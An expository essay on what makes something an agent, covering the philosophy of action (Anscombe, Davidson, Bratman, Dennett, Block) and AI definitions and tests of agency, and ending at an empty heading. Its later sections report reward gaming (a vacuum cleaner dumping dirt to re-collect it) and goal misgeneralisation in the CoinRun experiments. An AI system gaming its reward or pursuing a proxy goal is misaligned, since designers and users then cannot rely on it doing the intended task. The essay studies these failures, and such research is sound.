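# What makes something an agent: the philosophy of action applied to AI

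## What philosophers and engineers mean by an agent

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. In this field, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins from these definitions. Computer scientists have long used the word "agent" for any system that takes in information about its surroundings and does something to them in response. For a long time the two uses had little to do with each other. They are now discussed together because companies sell "AI agents" that can write code, send messages and run commands with little supervision, and people who hear about this software want to know whether it does these things in anything like the way a person does.

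The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes several senses of activity. In ordinary speech, even a fire acts on a log by burning it. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird are active in a stronger sense. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle picks out a still narrower class, the things human beings do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice. *Action* adds that not everyone considers reason the mark of the highest agency. On one reading of the Daoist ideal of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", the highest human agency lies beyond reason.

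### Raising an arm and having it go up

Most modern discussions start from an example by Ludwig Wittgenstein. When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up, but a sleeper's arm may also go up when somebody tickles them, without the sleeper raising it. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it. Most readers have taken him to be asking what else an action requires besides the movement. Early modern philosophers such as Descartes and Hobbes had already answered that a desire or an act of will causes the movement. Other readers think Wittgenstein meant to reject the question. On the reading in *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022), the question rests on a category mistake, Gilbert Ryle's term for putting a thing in the wrong logical class. If that is right, nobody can find out whether a machine acts by searching its internals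 for an additional component.

The usual answer to the arm puzzle has two layers. The outer layer is the standard conception of action. On this view, intentional action, roughly what someone does on purpose, is the basic notion, and other actions count as actions only through their connection with it. The view also closely ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason.

Suppose someone comes home at night and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar they didn't know was there. They turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, but both are things they did. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who did most to establish the conception, held that this is one event with several descriptions, and that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one of them. Alvin Goldman instead counted alerting the burglar as a separate action,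 generated by turning on the light. On both accounts, doing something by accident depends on doing something intentionally. It follows that a machine that never does anything intentionally cannot do anything by accident either, though things may still go wrong in it or through it.

According to the standard theory, also known as the causal theory of action, behaviour is intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action sensible from the agent's point of view, such as a desire for some result and a belief about how to get it. The words "in the right way" exclude deviant causal chains, in which an intention brings about the intended result by a fluke, so the person did not do it on purpose.

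Several philosophers accept the standard conception but reject the standard theory. They explain an action by the agent's goal without treating the goal as a mental cause. The choice affects what would count as evidence about an AI system. Someone who accepts the standard theory has to ask which internal states produced an output and whether those states count as beliefs or intentions. If they accept only the conception, they have to ask whether the output has a purpose or reason that belongs to the system.

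### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, in order to send poisoned water to a house and kill the people inside. Each "Why?" brings out a wider description under which he acts intentionally. If he answers "I was not aware I was doing that", he rejects the question for that description. Anscombe cautions that this answer may be a lie, and that a man found sawing a plank can hardly give it about the sawing (reproduced in God and the Good Life, *Anscombe's Intention*). She also held that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, and called this practical knowledge. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls the approach "strikingly social" because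 it begins from a question that one person can ask another.

Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) set out the causal view, on which the reason for an action is a desire paired with a belief, and this pair causes the action. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. Perhaps Larry also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, yet he went for the haircut, and Davidson saw no way to explain what makes this so except that wanting a haircut caused him to go. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, who reject this view, propose to look at what would have happened otherwise. On their account, Mary ate the asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it had it been healthy but tasteless, and would not have eaten it had it been delicious but unhealthy. The two sides dispute whether such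 facts can hold without an underlying cause. An experimenter can test a program this way, changing one possible reason and watching whether the behaviour changes, more easily than a person.

Michael Bratman, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1987, thought that explaining action only by desires and beliefs leaves out intentions about the future. Someone who finds Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for a holiday must choose one, and the resulting intention ends the deliberation and lets the person book a hotel. This works only if the person doesn't readily reconsider the intention. Bratman calls beings who can constrain their later thinking in this way planning agents, and he calls general intentions, such as exercising once a week, policies.

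### Three grades of agency

These theories mostly take a thinking adult as their model. But bacteria and cats plainly do things too, and some philosophers think that much of what humans do falls short of human action at its best. Philosophers therefore distinguish kinds of agency, which the following table compares.

| Kind of agency | What it takes | A living example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Pursuing a goal by adjusting to the surroundings, without any need for beliefs or desires | A bacterium |
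| Intentional | Beliefs, desires and intentions that bring about or guide behaviour | A cat stalking a bird, if cats have such states |
| Full-blown | Governing one's own motives, and taking a stand for or against them | An adult who feels an urge to drink and holds to a policy of giving it no weight |

The name "full-blown agency" is Bratman's. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues worked out the account of minimal agency behind the bacterium.

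The cat is listed with an "if" because Davidson would have excluded it. He thought that only beings with a language can have beliefs and desires, so he would put only humans in the middle row. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff attribute beliefs and desires to an animal when doing so best explains its behaviour, but that test is hard to apply because a simple drive sometimes explains a chase as well as a desire does. Daniel Dennett goes further and holds that ascribing beliefs and desires is appropriate whenever it leads to successful predictions.

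The same disagreement extends to artificial systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, little prevents us from calling them intentional agents on Dennett's view, while realists must first find the right internal states with the right content. A system that lacks full-blown agency may still act. Alfred Mele makes this point in defending the causal theory, which he says aims to explain intentional action, not its most admirable forms. The objection that a program "does not really choose its own values", if correct, applies only to the bottom row of the table.

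### The engineer's agent

Engineers require much less of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. A software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network traffic, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending network traffic.

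The behaviour of any such system is a function from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the chapter, Roli writes this function as *f* : *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of all possible histories of perception and *A* is the set of available actions. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A rational agent, in their sense, picks the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, which a designer normally chooses. A designer who scores a cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up has chosen badly, because the cleaner can do best by emptying its bag on the floor and picking the dirt up again.

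A thermostat easily meets the definition. It senses a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* calls the thermostat an agent whose preference for a pleasant temperature is built into its design, and adds that it "arguably does not know" what its preferences are. Course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list it under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents".

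Some computer scientists wanted a stricter definition. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that if every input counts as a perception and every output as an action, every program is an agent. They required that a system run over time, pursue its own agenda and affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because it runs once and stops, and the cheques it prints do not normally affect what it reads next. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that a thermostat still passes.

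Russell and Norvig use the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to discover which things are really agents. They add that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would serve no purpose. A philosopher who replies that a thermostat has no intentions has therefore not contradicted them. Readers make a mistake when they take "agent" in the engineer's sense and draw conclusions, about blame or trust for instance, that require the philosopher's sense.

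The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. For Poole and Mackworth, an autonomous agent acts without human intervention, so a self-driving car could qualify. Philosophers following Kant mean self-governance, the capacity to direct oneself by rules one has made. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe the contrast in terms of what is "up to" a thing. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover can work without a driver at hand, but whether it explores is not up to the rover. This is more an intuition than an argument, and someone who thinks the rover is autonomous in this sense might ask what makes pushing the glass up to the cat.

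### Language models, chatbots and AI agents

Most current "AI agents" are built around a language model, a program that estimates what comes next in a passage of text. Training automatically adjusts the program on vast amounts of text until it can do this. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot is a language model that its developers have trained further to give helpful replies, inside a program that passes it the user's messages.

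By itself, a language model just produces tokens. It can delete a file only because other software treats some of its output as instructions. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of an operation and the details it needs in an agreed format. The software then carries out the operation and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. A scaffolded agent is a language model that software runs in a loop of tool calls, usually with stored notes that serve as memory and a written plan, until the task is finished or something stops it. When people say that "the agent" deleted a file, they may mean the model or the whole system, and whether it acted may depend on which they mean.

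Developers train many of these systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system tries things out, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the system's observations to its outputs, much like Russell and Norvig's function from perceptions to actions. This kind of policy has little to do with Bratman's policies, which are commitments that a person has made and can go back on. A reinforcement learning policy covers everything the system would do in any situation, and the system need not have committed itself to anything.

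### A symposium in May 2026

On 22 May 2026, IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, brought philosophers and AI researchers together to find out whether they mean the same thing by "agency". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises the talks. The talks show what some philosophers and AI researchers think, but they are a poor guide to how common each opinion is, because there were only eleven panellists, chosen by the organisers, and several of them work on the ethics of technology.

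Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and named signs of it that an engineer can look for, including long-term planning and direct impact on the world. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher of mind and language, argued that today's language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. A system could show all of Maharaj's signs and still lack the beliefs, desires and intentions that Hattiangadi requires. Maharaj thought consciousness was unnecessary for the kinds of agency that matter to safety and governance.

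Some of the day's disagreements were about more than vocabulary. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning and cognitive science, and the philosopher Barandiaran used nearly identical criteria for an agent: it is distinct from its environment, it influences that environment, and some outcomes matter to it. Bergerot found rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning systems. Barandiaran found that current AI lacks the self-maintaining organisation of living things, and suggested calling it "intelligence without agency". They disagreed about what it takes for an outcome to matter to something, and whether a reward specified by a designer could ever be enough.

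Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, thought AI systems are not agents. He argued that they interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but pursue goals that people assign, whereas an agent pursues its own. Most of those present agreed that people assign the goals, but Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who divides agency into minimal, intentional and rational levels, was wary of concluding from this that AI systems aren't agents. He pointed out that biology and upbringing shape what humans want too, and cautioned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people.

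## Is a thermostat an agent, and is a bacterium?

A thermostat is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, and many people conclude that the definition is too broad. They are usually more willing to call a bacterium an agent, although it has no brain either. The standard theory of action doesn't distinguish the two, because neither has anything like human intentions. Either the bacterium has something else that the thermostat lacks, or people find it useful to describe the two differently.

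### Predicting a thermostat

Dennett distinguished three strategies people use to predict what things will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven without opening it up. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to do whatever would serve those wants. People predict each other this way, and chess players predict chess programs this way by asking what the best move would be, because nobody could work out the move from the electronics in time.

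According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing, and in calling it an agent, when doing so lets us predict its behavior successfully. Our willingness to describe a thing as wanting something doesn't show that it is an agent, since people attribute desires and intentions even to animated shapes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. We could suppose that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and we can predict that path from Newton's laws without supposing that the stone wants anything.

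Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues suggest why it is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions, and they predict the same behaviour. Dennett also pointed out in "True Believers" (1981) that the same control device, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little in it ties its "beliefs" to temperature in particular. As a designer adds more senses and more ways of responding, fewer and fewer situations fit the device's internal states, and Dennett thought there was no point in this process at which real belief suddenly began.

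Dennett denied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that this view puts agency in the eye of the beholder. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. An observer who tracks the "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid, can predict what will happen with far less work than one who computes every cell, but will occasionally be wrong. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this sort in behaviour. An observer chooses whether to look for them, but whether they help predict behaviour doesn't depend on that choice. He conceded that two interpreters might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own rate of error, and that there might then be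 no further fact about which interpreter was right.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour. Imagine that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence depends only on outward behaviour, and the example works equally well against the same idea about agency. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the machine would predict it very well, yet it seems to want nothing and to do nothing except look things up. The stored conversations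 are Russell and Norvig's function from histories of perception to actions, written out as a table.

Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 100<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>40</sup>, different conversations. A real system that converses well must therefore produce its answers more efficiently, so good conversation is strong evidence of something more than looking things up. Block had expected this reply, and answered that the machine only needed to be conceivable. I think both points stand, because they concern different claims. A conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the view that being an agent *consists in* being predictable from the intentional stance. But it does little to weaken the view that predictability is only evidence of agency, because we will only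 ever have to judge systems that somebody could build.

Another reply is that the real intelligence behind the machine's answers belongs to the programmers who chose them. This explains, without attributing any intelligence to the table, why the stance works so well.

### Weighing two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the better description of it maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent if the better description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well. The observer begins with even odds and updates them on the system's behaviour by Bayes' rule:

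P(agent | behaviour) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*)

Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is its probability under the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average. In one version of the proposal, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler descriptions count for more.

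Suppose, for illustration, that the rule for switching the heater takes 20 bits to state, the goal of keeping the room near the setting also takes 20 bits, and both predict the thermostat perfectly. Then the rule and the goal each contribute 2<sup>−20</sup>, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal took only 18 bits, the probability would be 2<sup>−18</sup> / (2<sup>−18</sup> + 2<sup>−20</sup>), which is 0.8.

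They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows 4<sup>24</sup>, or more than 10<sup>14</sup>, different rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 11.31 on the agent descriptions and 18.16 on the device descriptions, where a lower number means a better fit. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of *e*<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, to 1 that the triangle was an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it could have done so in 36. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more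 than 200 million to 1 that it was a device.

Some results depend heavily on which descriptions the experimenters allowed. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither kind of description fitted it well, because the method assumes that one of them must be right. If any computer program can count as a device, an observer can also redescribe every agent as a device by adding a planning routine of fixed length that works out the best way to reach the agent's goal and then does it. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for computing time as well as length, which would count against this kind of redescription.

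The method also uses only behaviour, so it would classify Block's machine as an agent. "It wants to converse sensibly" is a far shorter description than the machine's astronomically long table. Orseau and colleagues accept a milder case of this kind. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is a few words.

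### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They thought a definition should not depend only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves ideally for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

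Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and if it goes left the chance is 0.3. Now suppose that an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to find this out. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. If its position no longer has any effect on whether it gets cheese, a mouse that wants only the cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. (A related test of intention asks whether a system would act differently if someone had already guaranteed the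 outcome.)

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If an engineer changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts to what actions do but the trained policy generally doesn't once training has stopped. They would presumably say the same of Block's table, which agrees with the reply that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

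Language models are harder to classify. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, which suggests that only the training process counts, but its output also depends on the text it is given, which can include information about what an action does. A model that reads that the "save" command now deletes files will often stop using it. Its policy has changed if "policy" means what the model does in that conversation, but not if it means the whole function from texts to outputs.

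Kenton and colleagues leave the observer to decide whether to include the process that made the system and which variables to put in the causal model. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, for example, the method will label the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. They acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. Their method can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot helper share a single goal, it treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

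### What a bacterium has of its own

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) think that judging agency from a system's behaviour alone is much weaker than studying how the system is organised. They set three conditions, all of which an agent must meet.

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A clock's structure holds it together, but what counts as part of the clock depends on what people use it for. The philosopher Hans Jonas said that people accord an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if an agent were an individual only because an observer said so, the observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on. This argument shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all of them must, because the regress would stop at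 the first human being, who could then accord an identity to a thermostat.

Interactional asymmetry is the condition that a system be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent meets this condition by changing the terms of the interaction. The state of the system, *S*, and the state of its environment, *E*, each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. During certain periods *T*, an agent alters some condition *p* in *Q*, so that Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*). A person who dives off a cliff does this by leaping, which replaces solid ground with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues decided against requiring the agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird is still doing something when the wind carries it. They also decided against looking for statistical signs of which side influences the other,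 because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off one move in almost the same way once they are in the air.

The third condition is normativity, meaning that the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but the person does not regulate them by any norm, so they are not actions. Planets have no norms either, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

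A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. The thermostat column in the table below is extrapolated from what Barandiaran and colleagues say about clocks and robots.

| Condition | Bacterium | Thermostat | Language model |
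|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met: its metabolism makes and repairs its parts and its membrane | Not met: people make it and decide what belongs to it | Not met: people make and maintain it |
| Interactional asymmetry | Met: it powers and steers its own movement | Doubtful: it switches the heater, but only as the room's temperature dictates | Partly met: it responds to prompts, but its own output also shapes what it does next |
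| Normativity | Met: some chemicals keep it alive and others destroy it | Not met: its owner chooses the setting | Not met: its developers choose what training rewards |

Barandiaran and Almendros give several reasons for the last column. It is unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text, the mathematical operations on it and the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the program. Nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. They also observe that a model can often find the errors in its answer when a user asks it to, but doesn't notice them unprompted. This is weak evidence, and they note that developers now build this kind of self-checking into "reasoning" models. Their other arguments do not depend on how capable the model is. They accept that memory, planning and tools move a model further towards interactional asymmetry, so engineers could make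 a lot of progress on that condition without getting any closer to the other two.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that someone who thinks of the mind as information processing can comfortably call a language model an agent. The dispute is therefore over whether an agent needs norms of its own, and why a thermostat's setting doesn't count as one. Sebo points out that biology and upbringing shape what people want, but this does not quite answer Barandiaran and colleagues. They can accept that a norm came from outside as long as the system has made it its own and something happens to the system when it fails to meet the norm. A bacterium that finds no sugar eventually falls apart, while a thermostat in a freezing room is unharmed. Someone might still ask why falling apart should create a norm. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and few people would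 say that it ought to. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the flame does not regulate anything, because it does nothing different when the wax runs low. They also allow for psychological and cultural norms, not only those tied to survival. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person's identity as a network of habits that sustains itself through action, and an artificial system might in principle have such a network.

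A bacterium that meets these conditions may still fail the test of changed consequences. Barandiaran and colleagues chose a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism. It responds to how well a chemical feeds it, so it would presumably change course if the sugar stopped feeding it. A bacterium that only detects sugar molecules at its surface would probably keep swimming towards them, much as the thermostat keeps switching on a heater that now cools. Its descendants might evolve to do otherwise, but then the lineage would have adapted rather than the individual bacterium, just as the thermostat adapted only together with its designers.

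### Does the answer depend on a frame?

Every account so far has left some choice to the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They split the third condition of Barandiaran and colleagues in two, so that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system does not determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

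Whether a person and the stick they are using count as one system or two depends on what we want to explain. What counts as the source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues said. This kind of dependence is easiest to show for goals, because some goal fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful. We can also say that a policy adapts because its outputs vary with its inputs, or that it does not because it always gives the same output for the same input. The same ambiguity made it hard to say whether a language model's policy had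 changed.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. I doubt the argument, partly because it does not seem to address the claim that Barandiaran and colleagues care most about. They required a system to define *its own* individuality, while Abel and colleagues require only that it have a boundary. Observers can draw many boundaries around a bacterium, but the bacterium could still maintain one of them itself. Abel and colleagues could reply that deciding what counts as maintaining a boundary also requires a choice of variables. Perhaps it does, but they would need to argue that different reasonable choices give different answers for the bacterium.

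The other doubt is about the word "arbitrary", which Abel and colleagues use for these choices. Speed is relative to a frame too, but once the frame is fixed, the speed is a matter of fact, and some quantities are the same in every frame. If most sensible frames made the bacterium an agent and only strained ones made the rock one, the ordinary distinction between them would largely survive, even though agency is relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues do not rule this out. They leave open how to choose a frame and mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one candidate.

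### Whether "more of an agent" is one scale

Barandiaran and colleagues set a threshold, so a system that fails any of their conditions is not an agent. A threshold can still allow for degrees, just as a person has to be alive to be healthy but can then be more or less healthy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) combines a threshold with degrees for AI systems. It requires five elements: standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection among options under constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it may be, and above this minimum agency comes in degrees. But partial versions of the elements are enough, which makes the threshold less sharp than it looks. Somebody could argue that a thermostat's setting is a partial standing intent, and the dispute would then be about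 how complete an element has to be to count.

Other accounts replace the threshold with a scale. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but none in another that is essentially the same causal model. It proposes a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) treats modelling as the mark of agency, so a system with a more complex model is a more complex agent. A single scale of this kind is simple, but it would rank a large language model well above a bacterium, because the language model probably contains a far more complex model of the world. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude the reverse.

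The number that Orseau and colleagues calculate is a degree of confidence, so a probability of one half for the thermostat means that the two descriptions do equally well, not that the thermostat is half an agent.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in "Understanding Artificial Agency", replaces the single scale with a profile. He rates a system on how goal-directed and how autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons. We can sometimes rank two profiles without weighing these dimensions against each other. A cat scores at least as high as a thermostat on every one and higher on some, so it is more of an agent. But a bacterium acts directly on its surroundings without help and plans nothing, while a language model with no tools can write a long plan but can't carry out any of it. To say which is more of an agent overall, we would have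 to decide how much weight to give planning relative to autonomy. Someone worried about accidents might give most weight to direct effects on the world, and someone worried about the system's welfare might give most weight to whether anything matters to it, so they could rank the two systems differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

Sebo orders agency into three levels, minimal, intentional and rational, which can naturally be read as stages. That fits the history of life, in which simple self-maintaining cells came long before animals that deliberate. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency along this route, from protocells to human autonomy. Artificial systems may not follow the same order. If Barandiaran is right about minimal agency, a language model can produce plans and reasons without having the minimal agency of a bacterium. He would say that nothing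 without the lower level really has the higher ones. Someone who accepts the standard theory needn't agree, because that theory doesn't require an agent to maintain itself.

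## Whose goal did the CoinRun program pursue?

People who say that a machine only pursues the goals we give it must be able to say what its goal is. This can be hard even for a program that plays a very simple video game. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether reinforcement learning produces programs that can handle new levels. A computer can generate as many levels as the researchers need, and the program gets a reward only for touching the coin. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

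### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Its input was the screen's pixels, and its only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. It learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

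Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach an outcome its designers did not intend. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

The program's scores can be misleading, because a character that runs through the whole level will often touch the coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It ran past the coin rather than seeking it out. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm. They also made the coin invisible, and the program earned almost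 the same reward as before.

Varying the coin's position during training changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the levels, the program became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. Their original program had almost 100 million different levels to learn from, but the coin was at the end of every one, so the number of levels did not help.

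"Ran to the end" could mean that the program had learned to go right or that it had learned to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Training also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to correct the component that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

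The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at one purpose. By that standard the CoinRun system did badly, because its critic disagreed with its other component. But the critic doesn't choose moves, so the disagreement didn't affect how the finished program played.

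### Four things "the goal" can mean

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the score they train the system on (the blueprint), and the goal that best describes the resulting behaviour. For systems that take instructions, the user's request is a fourth candidate. The table compares CoinRun with a chatbot that researchers told to make a user say "banana".

| Candidate for "the goal" | CoinRun | The chatbot |
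|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | A program that collects coins | A helpful and harmless assistant |
| What training rewards | Touching the coin | Replies that people rate highly |
| What the trained system steers towards | The right-hand side of the level | The user saying "banana" |
| What the instructions ask for | Nothing, since it takes no instructions | The user saying "banana" once |

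Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which empties its bag on the floor to pick the dirt up again, goes wrong because its designer rewarded the wrong thing. CoinRun's designers did not make that mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the game's goal as correctly specified, because the program gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The system still steered towards something different from both what its designers wanted and what they rewarded.

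It is less clear what "steers towards" requires. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. They say the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. On their definition, the program had two goals during training, getting the coin and reaching the end, but only the second when the coin moved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter notion, internally represented goals, meaning something the system has learned that functions as a goal when the system selects its behaviour. Someone who accepts the standard theory of action would require at least this much, since on that theory the right internal states have to cause the behaviour.

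Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using the method of Orseau and colleagues, so a program counts as misgeneralising its goal only if describing it as an agent fits its behaviour better than describing it as a device. In a small grid world, the method gave a program that went to where its target used to be a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, and one that got stuck when it started from a new position a probability of 0.0674. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The omission matters because "press right, and jump when something is in the way" seems about as simple a description as "get as far right as possible", and the same kind of tie made the thermostat hard to classify.

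### Why a reward need not be an aim

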